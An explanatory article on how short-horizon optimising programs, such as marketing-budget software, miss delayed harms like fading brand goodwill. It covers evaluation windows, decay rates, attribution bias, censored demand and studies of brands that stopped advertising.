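# Detecting delayed harms that short-horizon optimising systems miss

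## What a delayed consequence is, and which automated systems face them

Many businesses let software decide how to spend part of their money, usually based on results that arrive within days or weeks. Some spending takes much longer to pay back. For example, a furniture retailer might have a program manage its marketing budget, with the goal of raising monthly profit. The budget covers search ads, which appear when someone types "buy sofa" and often lead to an order the same week, and television brand ads, which help people remember the retailer when they next need furniture. The television ads bring in few orders within the month, so the program stops them. Costs fall immediately, orders hardly change, and profit rises. A year later, sales are weaker because fewer people furnishing a home think of the retailer. By then the program has recorded months of good results, and nothing in its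 records connects the weaker sales to the cut.

Maintenance, staff training and customer service carry the same risk. Each costs money now and brings benefits later, often by preventing problems.

### The terms

The retailer's weak sales are a delayed consequence, meaning an effect that appears after the period in which someone judges the decision that caused it. Another example is a toothache that comes a year after someone skips a dental check-up to save money. Whether an effect counts as delayed depends partly on when someone judges the decision. Sales lost twelve months after an advertising cut are a delayed consequence for a retailer that reviews its advertising monthly, but not for one that reviews it every three years.

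The evaluation window is the length of time after an action during which its results count. A restaurant owner who judges a new menu by the first week's takings has a window of one week, which is too short to show whether the regulars came back. Online advertising systems have a formal version of this window. Google's help page *Conversion window* defines it as the number of days after a click or video view during which the system records a conversion, meaning a sale or some other result the advertiser wants. If the window is set to 30 days, the system does not count an order placed on day 31.

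A short-horizon optimiser is a person, rule or program that chooses actions by their results over a short period. For example, a shop manager whose bonus depends on the month's profit may well put off mending the roof. A program differs from the manager mainly in speed and consistency. It can make thousands of decisions a day and judges them all by their short-term results, whereas the manager may still suspect that the roof matters.

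Roofs, teeth and a retailer's reputation are all examples of a stock, which is something that people build up over time and that they use or lose over time. Physical fitness is perhaps the most familiar one. The decay rate is the share of a stock that disappears each period if nobody adds to it, so a tyre that loses 2 percent of its pressure every month has a monthly decay rate of 0.02. Write S for the stock, δ for the decay rate and a for whatever people add during period t. Then

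S(t+1) = (1 − δ) · S(t) + a(t)

and if the additions stop, the share left after n periods is (1 − δ) to the power n. At a monthly decay rate of 10 percent, 90 percent of the stock remains after one month and 28 percent after twelve. Most of it is still there at the first review.

Carryover is the part of an action's effect that occurs in later periods. If a plumber delivers leaflets in March, calls in June from people who kept the leaflet are carryover.

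The last term, discount factor, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a decision-maker gives to a result one period from now, relative to the same result today. Someone who values £100 in a year the same as £95 today has a yearly discount factor of 0.95. The weights multiply, so £100 in two years is worth about £90 today to the same person. An evaluation window is a cruder weighting that counts results inside it fully and results outside it not at all. But a low discount factor can neglect the future just as much. A weekly factor of 0.9 gives a result one year away a weight of about 0.004, so a program with that setting would practically ignore next year's sales even if it could forecast them perfectly.

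### Four cases that need different remedies

The obvious fix is to lengthen the evaluation window, which works when the effect is late but recorded. If a customer clicks an ad and orders a sofa six weeks later, the retailer's database records the order and its date, but a 30-day window leaves it out. The retailer can count for longer or, if it can't wait that long, predict late orders from early signs. However, advertising platforms limit the windows available in their own figures. Google's *About conversion windows* gives a range of 1 to 90 days, depending on where the conversions come from. Meta announced in *Ads Insights API metric availability updates* (2025) that from 12 January 2026 its data feed would no longer return conversions counted over 7 or 28 days after someone saw an ad. It would still return those counted over one day after a view or 28 days after a click. People mostly see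 brand ads without clicking them, so a retailer that wants to follow viewers for longer needs other data.

Other delayed effects go unrecorded. Nobody logs the person who needed a table and never thought of the retailer, or the wear inside a machine that nobody opens. Looking at the same data over a longer period won't reveal these effects. The company has to start measuring awareness or wear directly, for instance by asking a sample of the public which furniture shops they can name, or by inspecting the machines on a schedule.

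Records can also credit an effect to the wrong cause. Someone sees a retailer's television spots in spring, searches for the retailer's name in autumn, clicks the search ad and buys. The sale is recorded, but it is credited to the search ad. Counting sales over a longer window after the click can make this error worse, because more of the sales that television helped to produce are then credited to the click. The retailer can estimate television's effect by keeping the spots running in some randomly chosen regions, stopping them elsewhere, and comparing total sales, regardless of the recorded source. The regions that keep the spots form a holdout group (people or regions kept on the old policy).

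Finally, the loss may fall on someone outside the system's accounts. A program that manages a fleet of leased vans can skip servicing in the last year of the lease and leave the leasing company with worn engines. Everyone involved may already know this. Better measurement would not change the program's choices, because the total it maximises does not include the leasing company's loss. Someone has to add that loss to the total, through a charge or a contract term, or forbid the program from skipping the servicing. Sometimes the loss falls on another department of the same company. For example, a marketing program that promises next-day delivery to win orders leaves the complaints to customer service, which has its own budget.

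A single cut can fall under several of these headings. When the retailer cuts television ads, some of the customers it loses are never recorded. While the ads are still running, some of the sales they produce are credited to search ads. The retailer would need both a survey and an experiment to detect the harm.

### Which systems are short-horizon in practice

The horizon comes from the settings and the goal that people choose or leave at the default, not from the technology itself.

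Bidding programs, which set the price to offer for each advertising slot as it comes up, are the clearest example because their windows are public. Luis Rijo, who runs the trade news site PPC Land, explains in *Explaining AI marketing* (2026) that the marketer supplies an objective, a budget and some constraints, and software decides the rest. Google's program uses more than 20 signals at the moment of the auction, such as device, location and time of day, to predict a result and set a price based on it. By default Google counts conversions for 30 days in search and display campaigns, and its automatic strategies optimise for whichever window the advertiser picks. Jon Loomer's *How Meta Ads Attribution Works in 2026* gives a shorter default for Meta ads that aim at conversions on a website, which is seven days after a click and one day after a view or other engagement. His *How the Attribution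 Setting works in Meta Ads Manager* explains that this setting also affects delivery, so that Meta looks for people likely to buy within that time. Even Google's longest window ends nine months before the furniture retailer's sales weaken.

The public evidence is thinner for recommenders, the programs that choose which posts or videos each person sees. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief Susan Li credited the company's largest single ranking improvement for Reels, its short-video product, with a 0.15 percent increase in Instagram sessions. She singled out reshares and time spent as strong signs of a better match between content and viewer. All of these measure present use, so a viewer who watches more this month and tires of the app next year would count as a success on each of them. Meta may well track longer-term outcomes internally, and figures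 chosen for investors do not establish what the ranking models optimise for.

A pricing rule is short-horizon if it raises a price for as long as this week's margin keeps growing, because customers who feel overcharged may not leave until their contract ends. The rule would behave differently if its objective included renewals.

An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, gets its time horizon from its instructions. An agent with a budget and a monthly sales target has a one-month horizon, however capable the model is. Oguz Acar, a professor of marketing at King's College London, told Newsweek that such an agent can do very well on the metrics it is given while undermining what the company really wants. *AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing* (Daftari, 2026) also quotes Acar on an experiment in which teams working with AI agents produced 50 percent more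 advertisements per worker, with no significant overall gain in campaign performance. According to Acar, researchers know much less about whether greater autonomy adds commercial value once oversight costs and longer-term customer relationships are taken into account.

### How far marketing budgets were under automatic control in late 2026

Large platforms already allocate a great deal of advertising money automatically. Meta's Advantage+ tools choose a campaign's audience, placement and division of budget, while the advertiser decides how much to spend with Meta. Meta said revenue through the fully automated version reached an annual rate of more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2025). Meta (2026) reported total advertising revenue of $59.4 billion for the 2026 quarter. At that rate, annual advertising revenue would be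 about $237 billion, and just under a third of it would come through the fully automated tools.

Bidding has also become more automated elsewhere. In February 2026, DoubleVerify, a company that checks where online ads appear, surveyed 2,020 marketers in 25 countries (Rijo, 2026, *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds*). Half used outside AI tools to optimise bids, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Yet they still spent 9 hours and 58 minutes a week adjusting campaigns by hand, only 14 minutes less than before. DoubleVerify sells bidding software, so its finding that marketers saved little time is more believable than its finding that more of them use AI tools. Some platforms have also made automated bidding the default, as OpenAI did for new groups of ads in ChatGPT in August 2026 (Rijo, 2026).

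Estimates of how much control advertisers give AI over budgets vary widely with the survey question. McKinsey's *The agentic advertising economy* (2026), which draws on a survey of 182 US media buyers, reports that more than 90 percent of advertisers say they use AI to plan media, set budgets, target ads and create them. That figure combines four tasks, and "use" can mean asking for a suggestion. The research firm NewtonX asked 500 marketers narrower questions in May and June 2026 for StackAdapt, which sells ad-buying software, and 40 percent said they used AI for budgeting and bidding.

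The StackAdapt survey is also the best evidence on what advertisers will delegate. Rijo (2026), in *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds*, sets out the answers:

| What the AI does | Share of marketers comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Recommends actions, and people decide | 90% |
| Prepares actions for people to approve | 89% |
| Acts within rules that people set | 78% |
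| Acts on its own, with proven performance | 50% |

The last question did not specify how long a period the proof should cover, which is the whole difficulty with delayed consequences. The furniture retailer's program, for example, would have had eleven months of proof.

Practice did not fully match these preferences. In the same survey, 78 percent of respondents ran some automation that nobody had chosen, and 17 percent said no one was clearly accountable for a poor decision by AI. The sample is weighted towards North America, with 300 of the 500 respondents, and the marketers' answers are self-reported. StackAdapt also has a commercial interest in the finding, since its product is not fully autonomous.

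AI agents with real authority over money remained rare. The trade body IAB Europe found that 58 percent of respondents expected agents to be buying advertising in earnest within a year, but very few were already using them this way, and 48 percent had written rules for AI in advertising. Rijo (2026), in *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing*, points out that the survey had only 50 respondents, so its results indicate a general direction at best. Rijo also reports that Fluency, whose software handles roughly $3 billion of advertising spending, bars AI agents from acting on live budgets.

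The evidence suggests that software controlled much of the spending within each platform, while people mostly decided how much each platform received and how much went to brand advertising. A program with the authority to stop television advertising altogether would have been unusual. But a marketing manager can make the same mistake by comparing television with a platform's dashboard, which stops assigning credit seven days after a click, and then moving the money manually.

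The safeguards that advertisers ask for don't deal with late damage either. In StackAdapt's survey, 37 percent of respondents said a forecast of a change's impact would persuade them to delegate more, 36 percent named a trial on a limited budget, and 31 percent named an easy way to undo changes. A short trial shows only the effects that appear while it runs, and undoing a change restores last year's budget but not the goodwill lost since.

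### The order of the work

To catch such damage, a company first lists the stocks that the system's decisions can run down, because it cannot model or measure a stock it has not identified. It then uses past records to make a first estimate of how fast each stock decays and how much it contributes to later sales. These estimates can be misleading because companies often advertise most when they already expect to sell most, so the company next runs experiments where it can. It can use the results to build a simulation of the business in which a cut does its harm months later, and test the program there before letting it spend real money. If the program still cuts what it should keep, the company has to change the objective and test again. Once the program passes, the company gives it control of the budget a small part at a time, while people monitor the stocks as well as the profit.

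## Why short feedback makes a harmful cut look good

The invented example below illustrates the furniture retailer's mistake, using round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

### An invented example: the retailer stops its brand advertising

Suppose the retailer spends $100,000 a month on brand advertising. This builds goodwill, G, which the example measures in money: G is the profit that goodwill brings in each month, before the retailer pays for the advertising. Five percent of goodwill fades every month, and each dollar of brand advertising adds ten cents to the next month's figure. If a(t) is the spending in month t, then

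G(t+1) = 0.95 · G(t) + 0.10 · a(t)

Spending $100,000 a month adds $10,000 of goodwill each month. G stops changing at $200,000, where fading also removes $10,000 a month. After paying for the advertising, the retailer keeps $100,000 a month.

The advertising is well worth its cost. A dollar spent today brings in 10 cents next month, 9.5 cents the month after, then about 9 cents, and so on. These returns add up to 0.10 / 0.05, or $2.00.

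Now the program stops all brand advertising. In the first month goodwill is still $200,000, because earlier advertising built it, and there is no advertising bill, so profit doubles to $200,000. It then falls by 5 percent a month, so profit in month n is $200,000 × 0.95^(n−1).

| Month after the cut | Profit that month (it was $100,000 before) | Total gain or loss since the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | +$100,000 |
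| 6 | $154,800 | +$459,600 |
| 12 | $113,800 | +$638,600 |
| 14 | $102,700 | +$649,300 |
| 15 | $97,500 | +$646,800 |
| 24 | $61,500 | +$432,000 |
| 32 | $40,800 | +$25,200 |
| 33 | $38,700 | −$36,100 |
| 36 | $33,200 | −$231,100 |

Monthly profit stays above its old level for 14 months, and the first annual accounts after the cut would show profit up 53 percent. Cumulative profit stays ahead of where it would have been without the cut for about 32 months, because later losses first have to cancel the $649,300 gained early on.

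Most of the damage is already unavoidable by the time profit dips. Over 14 months the retailer has saved $1.4 million by cutting advertising that would eventually have brought in $2.8 million. Even if it restores the full budget in month 15, it will end up $1.4 million worse off than if it had never made the cut. Its accounts will still show a gain of $649,300 then, because about $2 million of the lost profit has yet to arrive. Restoring the budget would also look like a mistake, because profit in month 15 would be about −$2,500 instead of $97,500.

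### How long a window, and how much patience, the advertising needs

An evaluation window of W months counts only the first W terms of the series, so it credits each dollar of advertising with

0.10 + 0.10 · 0.95 + … + 0.10 · 0.95^(W−1) = 2 · (1 − 0.95^W)

A program that compares this credit with the dollar it spent will keep the advertising only if the credit is at least $1. This happens when 0.95^W is 0.5 or less, which means W is at least ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 months. With any shorter window, the program cuts the advertising. Each dollar is credited with 97 cents over a 13-month window and $1.02 over a 14-month window. Over 90 days, the longest window that Google offers, the credit would be about 29 cents. Over a full year it is still only 92 cents, so someone who carefully reviewed the results once a year would still conclude that the advertising loses money.

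The number 14 appears twice because in month 15 the retailer is missing the returns on 14 months of skipped spending, and a 14-month window counts exactly those returns.

The window needed to show that advertising pays depends heavily on the decay rate and the eventual return. If each dollar still returned $2 in the end but goodwill faded by 10 percent a month, 7 months would be enough. At 2 percent a month, the window would have to be 35 months. It would also have to be 35 months if goodwill faded at the original 5 percent but each dollar returned only $1.20. Short windows are therefore most misleading about stocks that fade slowly and spending that is only moderately profitable.

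Discounting gives a second threshold. If γ is the monthly discount factor, the value today of one advertising dollar's returns is

0.10γ + 0.10 · 0.95 · γ² + … = 0.10γ / (1 − 0.95γ)

This exceeds $1 only if γ is greater than 1 / (1 + 0.10 − 0.05), or about 0.952. Few companies are that impatient on purpose, since a monthly factor of 0.952 makes a dollar one year away worth only 56 cents. But a programmer can easily set such a factor by accident, because it applies to each step the program takes. If the program decides daily, even a factor of 0.99, which may look high, compounds to 0.74 over 30 days and reduces the value of the $2 of returns to about 25 cents. The program would keep the advertising only with a daily factor above roughly 0.998.

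The example assumes that every dollar of advertising returns the same amount, so a program that calculates that advertising is unprofitable stops all of it. Real advertising usually brings in less per dollar as spending grows, so a short window would tend to produce a deep cut rather than a total one.

A program with a long window and a discount factor close to 1 can still wrongly cut the advertising for any of the reasons below.

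### A model with no stock in it

Suppose the program predicts each month's income from that month's spending. In the example, advertising adds nothing to the same month's income because its effect starts a month later, so a program that has learned this relationship perfectly will set spending to zero every month. Judging the program on five years of total profit would not change its choices, because it cannot represent how spending in one month affects the next.

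In *From Content Factory to Capital Allocator* (2026), an article in INFORMS's operations research magazine OR/MS Today, Pavan Kunchala argues that much of marketing AI repeatedly solves a single-period problem, even though each action affects customers in later periods. His main example is a retailer whose software keeps sending discounts to loyal customers because they reliably respond. The software meets its objective because response rates rise, even as the customers tire of the messages and learn to wait for the next offer.

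Kunchala recommends describing the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard framework for decisions that affect later ones. The designer specifies a state (for instance, how engaged, tired or price-sensitive each customer is), the available actions, the reward, and how each action moves customers from one state to another. In the retailer's case, goodwill would be part of the state, and the equation for G would be the rule for moving between states.

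The article is conceptual. It compares a policy that seeks quick responses with one that seeks long-term contribution, but only by describing how the two would diverge. The reasoning is sound, as the goodwill example confirms. However, Kunchala also says that long-term contribution "often deteriorates" under systems that seek quick responses, and that even a coarse description of the state beats optimising without one. Both are empirical claims, and the article offers no data to support them.

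Some experimental evidence suggests that the state matters, though it comes from people rather than optimising systems. In *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, Gureckis and Love (2009) studied a task in which short-term and long-term rewards conflict, and found that cues about the current state helped people learn. For the retailer, regular awareness surveys would provide such a cue.

### Credit given to the last advertisement

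A program can include a stock in its model and still misjudge what adds to it. Last-click attribution, which *Beyond Last-Click* (2025) describes as the industry default, gives full credit for a sale to the platform that dealt with the customer most recently. Under this rule, the retailer's search ads get credit for sales that its television ads produced.

Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution*, warn that such rules can lead advertisers to cut the awareness campaigns that interest shoppers before they are ready to buy. They imagine an advertiser that spends $1,000 on an awareness campaign, which adds $2,000 of sales, and $1,000 on ads for specific products, which add $6,000. An accurate report would give the awareness campaign a quarter of the credit. But if every customer it won over clicked a product ad just before buying, a last-click report would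 credit all $8,000 to the product ads and nothing to the awareness campaign. The paper describes Amazon's own measurement product, so its authors have an interest in pointing out the weaknesses of simpler rules, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

*Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of new users that attribution credited to TikTok's paid channels with the number that controlled experiments showed those channels had added. In the eight reported comparisons, which cover two channels in two markets, attribution overstated the effect by 179 to 334 percent. It credited the ads with roughly three to four new users for every one they brought in, and the rest would have joined anyway. The researchers call the eight comparisons representative but withhold the overall figures as commercially sensitive. They conclude that attribution favours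 channels that capture existing demand over those that create it.

In the goodwill example, each dollar of brand advertising returns $2 in total. If last-click attribution credits more than half of that to search, the advertising appears to return less than $1 however long the window is. For a while after the cut, search ads still get credit for sales that come from the remaining goodwill. When those sales shrink, search appears to be getting worse.

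### Evidence that the system itself removes

Some decisions prevent the collection of data that would show they were wrong. Google suggests that advertisers choose a conversion window using a report on how long customers take to buy after an ad. But if an advertiser has already set a seven-day window, the report also stops at seven days. Lengthening the window afterwards does not recover the later conversions.

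Retailers have an older version of this problem, which researchers call censored demand. A shop records sales, and sales can't exceed stock. If the shop has four chairs and sells all four, the records don't show whether four people wanted one or forty did. When a program reduces stock to save money, sales will fall. If the program treats sales as demand, the lower stock will seem to have been enough.

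Chen, Jin and Qin (2026), in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, use a small example to show how little sales records with stockouts can reveal about demand. On any day, either one customer wants an item or nobody does. The shop's log shows no demand on 20 percent of days, demand for one item on another 20 percent, and an empty shelf on the remaining 60 percent. Half of the days with stock therefore had no demand. But the manager may have stocked the item when a forecast, which the log does not include, predicted a busy day, so demand may have been different on the empty-shelf days. Chen and colleagues assume a limit on how large that difference could be. Even within that limit, the true share of days without demand could be anything from 25 to 75 percent.

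It costs 0.30 to place an order, 0.20 to keep an unsold item and 0.80 to miss a sale. If an ordered item would go unsold on 25 percent of days, ordering costs 0.35 a day on average and not ordering costs 0.60. If it would go unsold on 75 percent of days, ordering costs 0.45 and not ordering costs 0.20. In either case, the wrong decision costs an extra 0.25 a day. The log is consistent with both rates, so we can't tell from it which decision is right, even with ten more years of the same records.

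The loss can also compound. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) analyses an airline that uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers. Some passengers would pay the full fare but take a cheap ticket if they can get one. When the airline offers more cheap seats, these passengers buy them, and full-fare sales fall. The airline concludes that fewer people want full-fare tickets and reserves fewer seats for them on the next flight, which lowers full-fare sales again.

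In one numerical example, a flight has 100 seats and the cheap fare is 70 percent of the full fare. The best policy reserves 95 seats for full-fare passengers. If the airline never updated its mistaken model, it would reserve 70 and lose some revenue. But when it keeps updating the model with its own sales figures, the number of reserved seats falls over many simulated flights to the worst possible level. The forecasting method is good, but the airline's earlier decisions have distorted the data.

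The furniture retailer could enter a similar spiral. As goodwill fades, fewer people search for its name. A program that sets budgets by the demand it observes could then cut spending even further.

### No trial of the alternative

Once the program has stopped brand advertising everywhere, it gets no new information about what the advertising would have achieved, so it can't correct its mistaken estimate.

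In the stock problem, a few deliberate trials help a great deal. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) calculates how far a shop's costs could exceed the lowest achievable costs, in the worst case, if it chooses its stock from past sales. When all past stock levels were below the highest possible demand, a standard method for censored data stops improving after a few tens of observations. But with 50 observations, replacing one with a day on which the shop deliberately ordered enough to see all the demand reduces the worst-case excess by about 23.5 percent, and replacing five reduces it by about 61 percent. The calculations assume a simplified shop that makes one order at a time and faces the same pattern of demand throughout.

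Overstocking a shelf can reveal missing demand on the same day, but testing whether advertising builds goodwill takes longer. If the retailer resumed brand advertising for one month, it would spend $100,000 and see $10,000 more income the month after. To a program with a short window, this result would appear to confirm that stopping the advertising was right.

People react to short trials in much the same way. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, had 78 students choose between two unlabelled options 250 times. The first option always paid 20 points more immediately. Each choice of the second gave up those 20 points but raised the payoff of both options by 7 points for each of the next ten rounds, a total of 70. Someone who always chose the first option would settle at 30 points a round, and someone who always chose the second would reach 80. Otto and Love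 compare the choice with that of an executive who can invest in equipment and training or cut costs to raise this year's profit.

Students who saw only their own payoff chose the long-term option in 49 percent of rounds. A second group also saw what the other option would have paid in that round, and chose the long-term option in 21 percent of rounds. The extra information was accurate, but it only made the immediate sacrifice more obvious. In that group, 19 percent of students tried the long-term option once and never again, whereas nobody in the first group did. A third group saw false figures that made the long-term option look immediately better, and chose it 90 percent of the time. A dashboard that reports each month's savings from the advertising cut gives managers the same kind of information the second group had.

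### Decisions made before the first result arrives

A program that reviews the retailer's budget monthly makes 14 decisions before profit falls below its old level, and one that adjusts spending daily makes more than 400. By then the program has probably also changed search bids, prices and promotions, any of which could explain the fall. Month 15 doesn't stand out either, because profit has already been declining by 5 percent a month from a record high, and a real company's profit also moves with the seasons and the housing market.

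Machine learning researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. A learner has to work out which of many past actions produced today's result. Some methods keep a fading memory of recent actions and divide the credit among them. This works only if the memory goes back as far as the action that mattered. A program whose memory covers a few weeks cannot attribute today's result to an advertising cut it made over a year ago.

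The delay also affects which evidence people use. Li and colleagues explain that attribution figures arrive every day for every campaign, while experiments are slow, expensive and cover only some channels. A manager setting tomorrow's budget therefore has attribution figures available, even though they are less reliable than experiments.

Finally, a program that doesn't account for delays can overcorrect when it detects a problem. If the retailer resumed advertising and results had barely improved after a month, the program might double the budget, then double it again, before the first increase had taken full effect. The best-known experiment on this kind of error tested people rather than programs.

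### People make the same mistake

John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, ran an experiment using a board game about distributing beer. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) reports the experiment, which *Management Science* published in 1989. Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own with the next player up the chain. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each week, every case in storage costs $0.50 and every case owed to a customer costs $1.00. The team with the lowest total cost wins the pot, which contains a dollar from each player.

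Players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customer demand changes only once in the game's roughly 36 weeks, rising from four cases a week to eight in week 5.

Teams spent an average of $2,028. A simple, well-tuned ordering rule that used only the information players had would have cost $204. Perfect play would have cost no more than that, so the players spent at least about ten times as much as they needed to. Customer orders only doubled, from 4 cases to 8, but factory orders rose to an average peak of 32. Players first ran out of beer and then, around weeks 25 to 30, had far too much.

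To find out why, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α · (target − stock − β · beer on order)

Here α measures how quickly the player tries to correct a shortage, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, but the players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of the beer on order. Sterman compares this with a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

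One factory player had a β of zero, meaning the player ignored what was already on order. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this player ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week for three weeks, before any of it had arrived. Orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in storage. Another factory player counted everything on order and kept the factory's swings smaller than the distributor's, even though the distributor's orders peaked at 50.

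Sterman collected records of 48 games but kept only 11, because the others contained too many bookkeeping errors. The most erratic games tended to have the most errors, so the results, if anything, overstate how well the players did. The players included MIT students and business executives. On average, the formula explained 71 percent of the variation in their orders.

Players in the beer game order too much and the furniture retailer's program spends too little, but both leave out effects that have yet to arrive. The players leave out cases of beer that are already on their way, and in month 14 the program leaves out about $2 million of lost profit that has not yet reached the accounts.

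After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed customers for swings that they and their teammates had caused, and some refused to believe the real figures. Many said they would have done better with a better demand forecast, but players who ignore beer already on order still order too much even with a perfect forecast. The retailer's managers could also blame the wrong cause in month 15, because a weak housing market or a new competitor would seem a more natural explanation than an advertising cut that had raised profit for over a year.

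Practice does not reliably solve the problem. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), Sterman and Mark Paich gave people a chance to learn from experience in a simulated market for a new product, but still found failures to learn. A retailer may get far less practice than those participants, since one cycle of decision and result takes almost three years.

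## Finding the activities whose benefits arrive late

The furniture retailer gets one lesson every three years or so, which is too few to learn from experience which cuts are dangerous. Before the program takes over, the retailer can find most of the likely dangerous cuts by going through everything the program will control and asking what past spending has built up. This requires people who know the business more than it requires statistics.

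### Going through the levers

A lever is anything the program can change, such as a budget, a price, a staffing level or the time between services. The list should also include activities the program can harm but does not control, like the customer service team that handles complaints about a rash delivery promise. For each lever, the company writes down the stock it feeds, how fast that stock decays, the first visible sign of loss, who would see that sign, and whether the company could reverse the loss.

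You can find the stock by asking what would still work next month if the spending stopped tonight. The retailer's delivery vans would still run because earlier servicing left them in good condition, so the stock is the condition of the vans. Orders from a search ad would stop almost as soon as the ad did, which suggests that the ad builds little or no stock.

Few people can state a monthly decay rate, but those who work with a stock can often guess how long it would take to lose half of it. If that takes h months, the monthly decay rate is

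δ = 1 − 0.5^(1/h)

A stock that halves in six months loses 10.9 percent a month, one that halves in a year loses 5.6 percent, and one that halves in three years loses 1.9 percent. A rough guess of the halving time is enough at this stage, because the company only needs to compare it with the evaluation window.

Losses usually show up in other measures before they show up in profit. The National Academies note, for instance, that well-maintained factory machines hold their tolerances better and produce less scrap and rework. A rising scrap rate can therefore reveal neglected maintenance while the machines are still running.

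The company should then name the person who would notice the sign, and check that this person has a way and a reason to report it. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, report that engineers in every organisation they studied routinely hid serious design problems from managers for fear of retribution. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

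Finally, the company asks what it would take to undo the loss. Some stocks refill slowly once spending resumes. Others cost more to rebuild than the cut saved, and a few never come back. For example, restoring the training budget won't bring back a retired mechanic who knew every fault in an old machine.

The activities to investigate first are those where the stock decays slowly compared with the evaluation window, nobody reports the signs of loss, and the damage is hard to undo. Slow decay does leave time to restore the spending if someone is watching the stock itself.

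### The retailer's list

The table applies these questions to five levers, assuming the retailer also runs its own delivery vans and designs some of its furniture. The entries are starting guesses, except for the advertising decay figure, which comes from the studies of packaged goods described below.

| Lever | Stock it feeds | Rough decay rate | First visible sign of loss | Who would see it | Can the retailer reverse the loss? |
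|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand advertising | People who think of the retailer when they need furniture | About 1% of sales a month | Fewer people name the retailer in a survey | Nobody, unless the retailer pays for a survey | Often, but a year of renewed advertising may not be enough |
| Maintenance | Condition of the vans | Slow for some months, then faster | More unplanned repairs | Mechanics and drivers | Yes for early wear, by taking vans off the road; no for a ruined engine |
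| Staff training | Skills of sales and warehouse staff | About 2% a month if a quarter of staff leave each year, plus whatever the others forget | More mistakes in orders | Supervisors | Yes, while enough experienced people remain to teach |
| Customer service | Customers' trust that the retailer will put things right | Unknown until customers next need furniture | More repeat calls about the same problem | Service staff | Partly, because some customers will already have gone elsewhere |
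| Research | Designs ready for future ranges | Slow, over several years | Fewer designs in progress | Designers | Yes, but new designs take as long as the old ones did |

In none of these rows is the first person to notice the one who reviews the program's monthly profit.

The rows also affect each other. Untrained mechanics maintain vans badly, so cutting training can speed up the decay in the maintenance row. Companies may well cut both at once. Repenning and Sterman explain that a maintenance manager who has to save money can't stop repairing critical equipment when it breaks, so the savings come from preventive work, training and upgrades. Oil & Gas Journal's *Engaging the entire organization key to improving reliability*, which draws on the chemical company DuPont's experience, warns that skills training and diagnostic equipment are easy targets for cost cutting.

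### What happened to brands that stopped advertising

For brand advertising, the retailer can compare its guesses with what happened to other companies. In 2021 Nicole Hartnett and colleagues at the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, an Australian marketing research centre, published a study of 41 beer, cider and spirit brands that had advertised on and off for almost two decades. When brands stopped advertising in mass media for a year or longer, their sales were down by an average of 16 percent after one year, 25 percent after two and 36 percent after three, compared with the last year of advertising.

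Gelzinis, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) give more detail in *What happens when brands stop advertising?*, an earlier report on this research for the institute's sponsors. They count 57 stops, of which only 34 lasted into a second year. In the other 23 cases the brand had resumed advertising or dropped out of the data. The averages for later years therefore describe a smaller and different group. They look worse because brands that grew during the pause were quick to resume advertising and so are missing. They also exclude brands that lost nearly all their sales and left the market, which makes the averages look better.

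Small brands declined fastest. Big brands, which sold more than a million units a year, stayed roughly steady for one or two years. Gelzinis and colleagues suggest that people are reminded of a big brand by things other than its advertising, such as using it, seeing others buy it or passing a shop display. A small brand depends more on its advertising.

Resuming advertising often failed to undo the damage within a year. Fourteen brands paused for one year and then started again. After a year of renewed advertising, only two of the five that had been growing before the pause and three of the five that had been stable were back on their earlier trend. The researchers suggest that shops may have given the brands less space during the pause. With so few brands, the exact proportions mean little, but the retailer would be unwise to assume that sales will recover once it restores an advertising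 budget.

The pattern also appears in other products and another country. In *When brands go dark*, Phua, Hartnett and colleagues (2023) followed the market share of 365 US brands, in 22 categories of consumer goods, that stopped advertising for at least a year. Market share was down by an average of 10 percent after one year, 20 percent after two and 28 percent after three, according to *When Brands Go Dark* (2023) from the ARF, the advertising industry's research body. These are percentages of the brand's earlier share, so a brand with a 5 percent share would have 4.5 percent after a year. Small brands and those already losing share again did worse.

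The US figures are close to a constant loss of 10 percent a year, which would give 10, 19 and 27 percent. That is a little under 1 percent a month, much slower than the 5 percent a month in the invented goodwill example. But the table measures sales, and goodwill may be fading faster, because people also buy out of habit or because the product is on the shelf in front of them. If only half of a brand's sales depended on past advertising, that half would have to shrink by 20 percent in a year to reduce total sales by 10 percent.

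### Brands that were already in trouble

The reasons companies stop advertising can also affect sales. For example, an owner who expects a supermarket chain to drop a brand may cancel its advertising first. Sales then fall after the advertising stops, but they would have fallen anyway. Both studies compare each brand's sales with those in its last year of advertising, so the averages can't separate the effect of stopping from the effect of whatever prompted it.

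Gelzinis and colleagues divided the brands by their sales trend before the advertising stopped. In 20 of the 57 cases the brand was already declining, and all of these brands kept declining, with sales halving on average within two years. In another 19 cases sales had been stable, and on average they stayed stable for two years after the advertising stopped, then fell substantially. The overall average fall of 16 percent in the first year is therefore a poor guide to what a healthy brand would lose.

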